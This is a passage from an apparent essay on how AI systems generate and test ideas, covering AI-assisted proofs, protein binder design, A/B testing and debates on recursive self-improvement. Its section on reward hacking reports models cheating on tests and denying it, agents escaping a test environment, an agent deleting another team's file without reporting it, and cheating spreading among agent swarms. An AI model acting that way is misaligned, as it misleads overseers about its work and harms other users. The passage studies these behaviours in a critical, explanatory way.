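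Audrey Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley made the general argument in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025). They used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, on several research problems. One was how to spread the load over the available chips when running language models that divide their work among many specialised parts. The evolved program ran about five times faster than the version engineers had written and spread the load about as evenly.

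These gains depend on how well the test workloads represent the real ones. A rule that does well on last year's jobs may do badly when customers start sending different ones. Alchian saw the same problem in copying last year's most profitable firm. Google could guard against this by trying the rule on real machines and monitoring the results, which would be harder to do with a new bridge design.

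### The mathematical results of 2026

Lean can check a proof as strictly as a computer checks 4,096 equations, but it gives no partial credit, so a proof with one irreparable gap fails just as nonsense does. Searching for a proof therefore seems like opening the lock that gives no sign until all 20 dials are right. Mathematicians can get around this by breaking the theorem into smaller statements, called lemmas, which Lean can accept or reject one at a time. Each proved lemma is then like a click from a dial on the worn lock, although someone still has to think of lemmas that lead to the theorem.

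The strongest results of 2026 came from language models that reason at length and did not use AlphaEvolve's database of scored programs. The first famous one came in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. After checking the proof, the company measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. The number of attempts matters because only some of them find such a proof.

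Choosing a problem can also be a search. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. Those failures don't weaken the ten proofs, but nobody can calculate a success rate from the successes alone. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that some of these problems were never very hard. Experts and students may spend less time on a problem with a reputation for difficulty, so an easy solution can go unnoticed.

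OpenAI's largest effort that summer produced the most detailed record of how a group of AI agents divided up a problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of agents, each a copy of an unreleased language model, proved that it can.

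On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, OpenAI's researchers set agents to work on all the open ones. They told some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also included easier problems, such as the same question for a fluid without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents answered in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and put the new solution into their prompts. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

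The winning group of about 10,000 agents produced its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The company said the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

This was trial and error on a large scale. The researchers produced variety by assigning different goals, and they retained partial results by passing them from group to group. The arrangement resembles the partly connected groups that did best in Derex and Boyd's experiment. But Lean was used only at the end. Until then, the filter was judgement about which lines were promising, which came from the agents' own reasoning, Codex and the researchers.

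The agents also reasoned at length, generating about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 13 million each, which is as much text as a hundred long novels. An agent that writes this much tries an approach, sees where it fails and tries another, so a good deal of the trial and error happened within single agents' reasoning, which Campbell would have called a vicarious selector.

In October OpenAI released several hundred more results at once. Torres, following *Quanta Magazine*, counts 377, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706. According to *Quanta*, most came from a single prompt with no further human input, so in these cases sustained reasoning probably contributed more than any exchange between agents. The search may still have covered many problems.

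The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came about differently, with Levent Alpöge guiding Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. He began the search in a simpler mathematical setting, then moved it to one that might let him combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. This is closer to the Wright brothers than to a burglar, because somebody with deep knowledge chose the direction and used the result of each step to choose the next. The number of approaches they abandoned would show how much foresight they had, but a finished proof leaves out failed attempts.

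An earlier attempt on the same problem had succeeded by accident. Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude failed but found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis describes. Two of the company's mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, examined the work to identify what was new. As with Honda's small motorcycles, the useful result was not the one people had asked for, and it mattered that someone recognised it.

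On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a Navier–Stokes result. It is stronger than OpenAI's because it does not need the smooth outside force that OpenAI's proof allows to push the fluid. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof follows one of the routes experts had expected, which is to compute an approximate solution that keeps its shape as it shrinks and then use rigorous theory to turn it into an exact one.

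Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, ranked that day's results by how well people understood them. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only as computer code. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians know that the theorem is true but not yet why the proof works, much as the Lille students passed on faster wheels that they could not explain. Automatic checking makes this possible because it lets people accept a proof that nobody understands.

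### Raising the score without doing the task

Checkers can also accept candidates that satisfy them without doing the task. AI researchers call this "reward hacking", and it is the severe form of Goodhart's law. The problem is older than language models. In the early 1980s, the discovery program EURISKO rewarded its internal rules for helping to create valuable concepts. One rule rose to the top by listing itself as a creator of concepts that other rules had made.

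Today's language models do this more inventively. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test environment that month and into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

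Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at a set of cybersecurity tasks to measure how much cheating distorts a score. On average the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1 per cent of the time, so the checker accepted 37 bad results in every hundred passes. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more.

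Cheating is much rarer in some models than in others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case that did not involve a test score, an agent asked to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

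Even a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent can spoil a large search. Suppose that on a hard problem, one attempt in 1,000 solves it and eight in 1,000 fool the checker. Eight of every nine accepted candidates are then cheats. On an easy problem that half of all attempts solve, the same eight cheats would make up less than 2 per cent of accepted candidates. Gray Swan's rates come from ordinary tasks and may not carry over to hard problems, but this arithmetic is why a search for something very rare needs a much better checker than a routine job does.

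Keeping a record of past work can spread cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94 per cent did. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which suggests that they were not simply treating acceptance as permission. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

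The habit carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

The Wright brothers kept measurements of bad wings because they were useful. A record of rejected cheats is also useful to agents, but it can help them cheat. This is less of a risk for AlphaEvolve, because its database stores only programs that work and score well. But a cheat that the checker accepts will have a high score, so AlphaEvolve will give it to the language model as an example to build on.

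People have to notice cheats before they can remove them. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on human readers or model judges to find cheats, and that both can miss them. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can record each time a model takes one. This method reliably measures use of the planted shortcuts, but it can't count any others.

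Lean is the hardest checker to fool, and its developers have had to work to keep it that way. Every Lean proof has to pass a small trusted program, the kernel. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and many bugs turned up in the kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any agent try this unless asked to. He wrote one of the two checkers that are proven never to accept a false proof, and it was ready just in time for the Riemann hypothesis.

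A checker that makes no mistakes can still accept a proof of the wrong statement. To rule that out, the Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. They also checked an inert copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original could not affect.

An automatic checker confirms only the proof it examines. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the accompanying written proof. The theorem is proved, but Lean has not checked the written argument that people will read.

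Mathematicians could agree on what they wanted because the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines, and experts had examined the Lean version of it before anyone had a proof. Nobody can specify as exactly what soup people will like.

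## When only a laboratory, a user or a market can test the idea

Somebody has to cook a soup and serve it to find out whether people like it. Drugs, drones and restaurants need real trials too. Machines can now suggest thousands of each, but several writers argue that this will lead to little real innovation, because the test that matters happens outside the computer.

*Why AI Cannot Innovate*, by the blogger oscarmdavies, makes the crudest version of the argument. It argues that AI chooses the words people have most often put together, so it can only repeat what is popular. If AI ignored popularity, it would have to choose words at random, like the monkey at a typewriter that eventually produces *Macbeth*. The post argues that no program could then find the play among the gibberish, because a program implements a theory that somebody thought up, and nobody has a theory of how people recognise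 good ideas.

This is a poor description of language models, since training by reward can favour an answer that was never popular. The claim about recognising good ideas is also false in general. Lean can pick out one valid proof among a million invalid ones. Xu and colleagues trained a small model to screen programs using past results, without anybody writing down a theory of good programs. Diners can also judge soup without a theory of it. A better argument starts from the fact that nobody has built a reliable checker for plays, or for most products that people buy.

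### Reed's argument

The writer Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, wanted to refute a particular forecast. According to that forecast, AI systems that can do AI research will soon build successors better than people at everything, mostly inside data centres and before the rest of the world notices. He warned readers that some of his claims were bombastic and that one of his main premises was partly a guess. His argument runs roughly as follows:

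1. Nobody, human or machine, gets good at most tasks without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the records that a model would need to practise most tasks. People have written a great deal about how to run a restaurant, but they have seldom recorded each decision and what came of it.
3. Learning more from each example does not help when there are no examples.
4. Simulated practice cannot fill the gap. A system that does not yet understand a task cannot tell whether a simulation is scoring it correctly. And some of the information does not exist until people act, because buyers reveal what they want only when they choose.
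5. An isolated system can therefore improve only against its own tests. For most tasks, useful feedback will come from putting AI to work in the world, which is slow and expensive.

The title refers to Goodhart's law. The isolated system's scores would keep rising, but its abilities outside the laboratory would not improve as much.

Reed's best evidence for the second premise is the exception to it, programming. Models are unusually good at it, and programmers had already put huge amounts of finished code on the internet. That code is the product itself, whereas a restaurant review only describes a meal. Reed found the opposite with Dominion, a popular card game. Claude has read plenty about the game and writes fluent advice on it, but plays it rather badly. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

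For the fifth premise he points to SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software and a program checks whether each repair works. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that the program accepts. A company therefore can't tell from a rising score alone whether its model is producing more repairs that people would use.

The first premise is harder to assess. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for models. Mechanize reports that one engineer spends about a week on an exercise that corrects a single failure, which would be a strange way to work if practice on one task transferred easily to others. But people also learn one task from another, and a cook who has never made lentil soup will make it better than a plumber will. The premise depends on how far skills transfer, and Reed admits he may have this wrong.

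Richard Sutton's objection in the 2025 interview with Patel was less about whether the records exist than about whether the same system both acts and learns, as an animal does. A company that followed Reed's advice and trained its next model on its customers' experience would supply the missing data, but the model that made a mistake would still have learned nothing from it.

### Proteins that had to stick

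Protein design is a good place to test these premises because computers generate the designs, which then have to be tested in a laboratory. A binder is a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a protein on the surface of a virus. A computer can predict whether a design will stick, but the only way to be sure is to make the protein and measure whether it does.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence that small designed proteins bound five targets. GPT-6.2 worked out the proteins' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and screened the candidates. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the laboratory tested 322 designs and that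 35 of them, or 10.9 per cent, bound their targets. Each target had at least one binder.

If each design had a 10.9 per cent chance of binding, whatever the target, a batch of 20 would include at least one binder about nine times in ten. That is far better than guessing, but specialised tools have had higher success rates. RFdiffusion reached 19 per cent in its original paper, and mini-binders from newer specialised models succeeded between 36 and 88 per cent of the time, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). The comparison is rough because the targets differed.

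OpenAI also had its models rewrite parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines, 179 still bound. Changes to these working antibodies succeeded about two-thirds of the time, compared with about a tenth of the time for new binders. If Campbell was right, experts' foresight should also weaken as they move away from what is known.

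In a larger experiment from Anthropic, described in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two Claude models a guide of about 16,000 words on running a design project. The guide named the targets but suggested no shape or sequence for any binder. Claude read about each target, chose where on its surface to attach a protein, installed open-source design programs, generated candidates, scored them by computer and returned 30 ranked designs per target. A project on a single target ran for 24 hours with a computing budget of $10,000. Two commercial laboratories then made and tested the designs, which nobody had changed.

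The laboratories could interpret the results for 15 of the 16 targets, and 354 of the 1,320 designs for those targets bound (27 per cent). In an earlier public competition on one target, RBX1, only 9 of 245 new designs had bound. Claude had 28 of 90 designs bind to RBX1, and its best bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner. The comparison is not quite fair, because Claude's reading list included results from that competition, so its designs could build on other people's trials.

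This is awkward for Reed's first premise, since Claude had never practised in a laboratory. But Claude drew on other people's practice, because the design programs had learned from protein structures that researchers had measured over decades, and experts had written the guide. Biologists keep unusually good records of their experiments and the results. The result therefore shows that code is not the only field with a usable record, but it doesn't show how well Claude would do in a field without one.

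Claude's ranking of the binder designs depended mostly on scores from programs that predict the joint shape of a binder and its target and estimate how reliable the prediction is. The scores helped. In the three main sets of projects, the designs that Claude ranked first bound 49 per cent of the time, the top five 44 per cent, and all 30 together 28 per cent. But none of 90 designs bound to a bacterial protein called MBP, although a test with a known binder confirmed that the MBP was working normally. The typical score for these designs was only slightly below that for designs targeting VEGF-A, a human growth factor, where 54 of 90 bound. Before the laboratory tests, the scores gave little sign that one project would fail completely and the other would be among the best.

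The laboratories were not perfect filters either. They used different methods and disagreed about binding on 11 per cent of the designs that both measured. One target clumped together during the test, so 120 designs produced no usable result. Binding is also only one step towards a medicine, since a protein that binds well in a dish can be useless or dangerous in a patient.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes reliance on laboratory tests as normal in biomedicine. These tests are slow, costly and only partly informative, unlike the automatic checks available in mathematics and program search. Laboratories have confirmed some findings produced by AI systems, but the paper calls the full loop, in which a result changes the hypothesis and the new hypothesis goes back to the laboratory, "still often anecdotal".

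In the protein experiments, Anthropic and OpenAI both had variation and a real filter, but neither carried the survivors into another round. Claude improved its designs over many rounds on the computer but had only one round of laboratory tests, so no design was based on another's laboratory result. OpenAI ran two rounds of tests, but the second was for a different task. Anthropic published the measurements for every design it could test, including the failures, so others can start from them.

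### Users as the filter

Companies with websites can test a change on their users in days. They show a new version of a page to a random sample of visitors, show the old version to the rest, and compare what the two groups do. Because visitors are assigned at random, a boom or a holiday affects both groups equally, which removes Alchian's worry about changing conditions.

In 2012 an employee at Microsoft suggested a small change to how its search engine, Bing, displayed advertisement headlines. Managers thought it unimportant, and it went untested for more than six months until an engineer tried it on a random group of users. Revenue rose by 12 per cent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States. Microsoft has tested thousands of ideas this way, and only about a third improved what they were meant to improve. Another third made no clear difference, and the rest made things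 worse. Experienced staff had thought these ideas worth building, so their foresight was modest.

The number of visitors limits this kind of feedback. Suppose 5 per cent of the people who visit an online shop buy something. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new page raises this to 6 per cent, with the usual safeguard against false alarms, the shop needs about 16,000 visitors. If the new page raises it only to 5.1 per cent, the shop needs about 1.5 million. A language model can write a hundred new pages in a few minutes, but a shop with 10,000 visitors a week would take about three years to test them one at a time, even if it were looking only for the improvement to 6 per cent.

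Users' immediate responses may also mislead. A page that tricks people into buying more will win the test but lose customers a year later. Feedback from use is plentiful when the effect is quick and easy to count, but scarce when the effect is slow, as with a school curriculum, or when each trial is large and unusual, as with a factory.

### Whether it helps that mistakes hurt

Tests outside the computer tend to have the same three drawbacks that the traveller leaving Chicago faced. They take money and time, a mistake can harm whoever made it, and someone else judges the result. The protein experiments help to separate these drawbacks.

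Money and time limit the number of trials. Claude had to choose 30 designs for each target because somebody would have to make them all, but the expense did not make the measurements more accurate. Time is the harder limit to overcome, because one round has to finish before the next can build on it. Ten rounds of 100 tests can improve a design far more than a single round of 1,000. A laboratory with enough money can run 1,000 tests on the same day, but if each round takes two months, ten rounds still take 20 months.

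Nobody was harmed when 966 of Claude's protein designs failed to bind, and the sensors would have been no more accurate if each failure had closed a company. Accurate outside tests can evidently work without causing harm, but somebody has to act on the results. A large firm may know from its sales that a product has failed and go on making it for years because a senior manager is fond of it. A small firm that does this runs out of money, and bankruptcy removes the product whether or not anyone accepts that it failed. A program can also discard bad variants automatically without hurting anybody, as AlphaEvolve does when it stops building on programs that score badly.

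Harm also makes people think before they try, which can be useful if they have some foresight. Suppose an inventor can tell how likely each idea is to work, and the ideas are spread evenly from hopeless to certain. If failure does no harm, the inventor tests everything and half the ideas work. If each failure loses as much as a success gains, only ideas with a better than even chance are worth trying. Three-quarters of those work, and the inventor runs half as many tests, but gives up a quarter of the ideas that would have worked, all of which looked unlikely. That may be a good trade-off when tests are expensive, but it is a very bad one when a single unlikely idea could be worth more than all the rest.

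The threat of harm does not help an inventor who cannot tell good ideas from bad, because it reduces the number of trials without raising the success rate. It is therefore most useful for routine improvements, which experts can judge fairly well, and least useful for strange ones. Societies seem to have recognized this, since limited liability and bankruptcy law cap what a founder can lose, and investors who back new firms expect most of them to fail.

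Punishing failure also gives people a reason to hide it, and AI agents that developers reward only for passing have learned to fool the checker. Nor can people learn from a failure that kills them, as Lilienthal's crash did, whereas the Wright brothers learned from every bad wing they tested in their wind tunnel. During training, developers can subtract points when a language model's proposal fails, which ought to discourage careless proposals much as the threat of hunger does in people. I see no reason to think a machine needs to suffer for its mistakes before it can innovate.

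People can judge an idea more accurately when a wrong judgment costs them money. Someone can politely tell a survey that they would buy a healthier soup and lose nothing, but buying the soup takes money they could have spent on something else. Markets are informative partly because buyers spend their own money, and this is hard to reproduce inside a data centre.

### Calibrated scores, simulators and working agents

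One reply to Reed is that a cheap test can stand in for an expensive one if a few real results show how far to trust it. Shanehsazzadeh did this before the Claude projects began, using an existing dataset that recorded which of 3,532 designed proteins had bound their targets (391 had). Shanehsazzadeh ran several prediction programs on these designs to find which scores best picked out the binders. A combined score from three programs did better than the best predictor earlier researchers had reported, and Claude then used it to rank its own designs.

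Calibrating a score does not take many tests. If its true correlation with quality is 0.6, an estimate from 30 real results will usually fall within about 0.23 of that value, and an estimate from 100 results within about 0.13. But a score that works on ordinary candidates can fail on the extreme ones that a large search picks out, as happens when its errors are heavy-tailed. The laboratory tests covered the candidates at the top of Claude's lists, and the first-ranked designs bound more often than the lower-ranked ones, so the score was still informative there. However, it had only 30 finalists per target to separate, and it might fail in a much harder search.

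Another response is to build better simulators. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing a protein around a required feature, 43.7 per cent of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion, according to 凤凰网. No laboratory has yet confirmed the advantage. In *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, an account of earlier work on proteins, OpenAI called computer-only tests of protein models "often of limited value", since a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

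Physics stays the same while engineers improve their simulator, but Reed argues that with markets, the thing to simulate does not exist yet. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy alone, and the plan is usually worthless soon after the game begins because the other players do things he did not foresee.

This seems right about some preferences and too strong about others. People liked acid in their food before anyone put lemon in lentil soup, so a cook who knew their tastes could have predicted that they would like it. A simulator trained on past purchases could do the same for many small changes to familiar products. It would do worse where people's choices depend on one another, as when a telephone's value depends on who else has one, or when a rival responds by cutting its prices. Honda's executives learned in 1959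 that Americans wanted small motorcycles when people in Los Angeles kept asking about the executives' own. A survey of people who thought of motorcycles only as large and loud might well have missed that demand.

The last reply is that AI systems are no longer isolated, because people already use them for real work. Reed accepts this. He notes that AI companies use their own programming tools all day, which gives them the feedback he thinks is missing elsewhere, and that a company could create its own feedback by building factories and recording the workers. Deployment is what he recommends, so it doesn't refute his argument, but it limits what the argument can show. If firms everywhere use AI agents and let developers learn from the results, records for restaurants and factories will start to accumulate, and the dispute will be about speed.

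Reed concludes from this that institutions with detailed records of real work, such as hospitals and armies, have more bargaining power over AI companies than they may realise. He mentions Ukraine, whose data on drones in combat no laboratory could generate.

### How fast the gap might close

In May, Reed listed Dwarkesh Patel among those who shared his view that progress would depend on wide deployment. By November Patel had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

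He bases this largely on mathematics. In about three years, models went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel concedes that they are best at the parts of mathematics that a computer can check, and he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open new fields. But he thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the understanding and ideas it leads to, while AI companies mostly want a training method that works, whether or not anyone can explain it. Trying many combinations of known ideas and having a computer score each one suits that goal well.

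Patel reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. According to Anthropic, Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

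One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody has to define a score before a system can raise it, and that defining one the system can't game is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered with examples of scores he thinks measure general ability, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that good learning methods tend to work beyond the task they were designed for. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for images.

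The generality of learning methods is a serious difficulty for Reed, who doubts that isolated researchers could even recognise a better method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Unfamiliar games are varied problems, and a computer can score them. But a better method would still need real trials in a new field, though fewer of them. A model that learns to run restaurants ten times as fast as a person still has to run one. Patel's forecast could easily hold in fields where a trial takes a week, but not in fields where a trial takes ten years, unless simulation replaces most of the trial.

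Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect rapid improvement and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they disagree with Patel about what the tests measure. They see "a growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and the easily checked tasks used in most evaluations of progress towards automated research. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers firmly rejected them.

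METR's later work points to the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failed evaluations are relevant to Wu's objection because Patel's view depends on machines designing measures worth improving, or on people continuing to design them for the machines.

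To see why the size of this gap matters, suppose that 80 per cent of the work in AI research consists of well-defined tasks and 20 per cent is judgement about what to try and how to measure it. If AI does the well-defined tasks ten times as fast and the judgement no faster, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the well-defined tasks instantly, research would go only five times as fast. Patel's prediction of several years' progress in one year is compatible with this limit, but for progress to keep accelerating, the judgement would have to speed up too.

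Benjamin Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, thinks that AI will keep improving at tasks that are hard to check. He says sceptics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks. He thinks that training methods still work on them but take longer, and that skills from easily checked tasks carry over. He admits that research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

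One set of rejected papers can't show whether there is a lasting limit or a two-year delay. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models, and if Todd is right, reviewers should soon begin accepting some of the papers. The answer will take longer in medicine, because new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and his colleagues think people too often end the discussion there. They want to know which parts of those trials a computer could replace, and which rules make the rest slower than safety requires.
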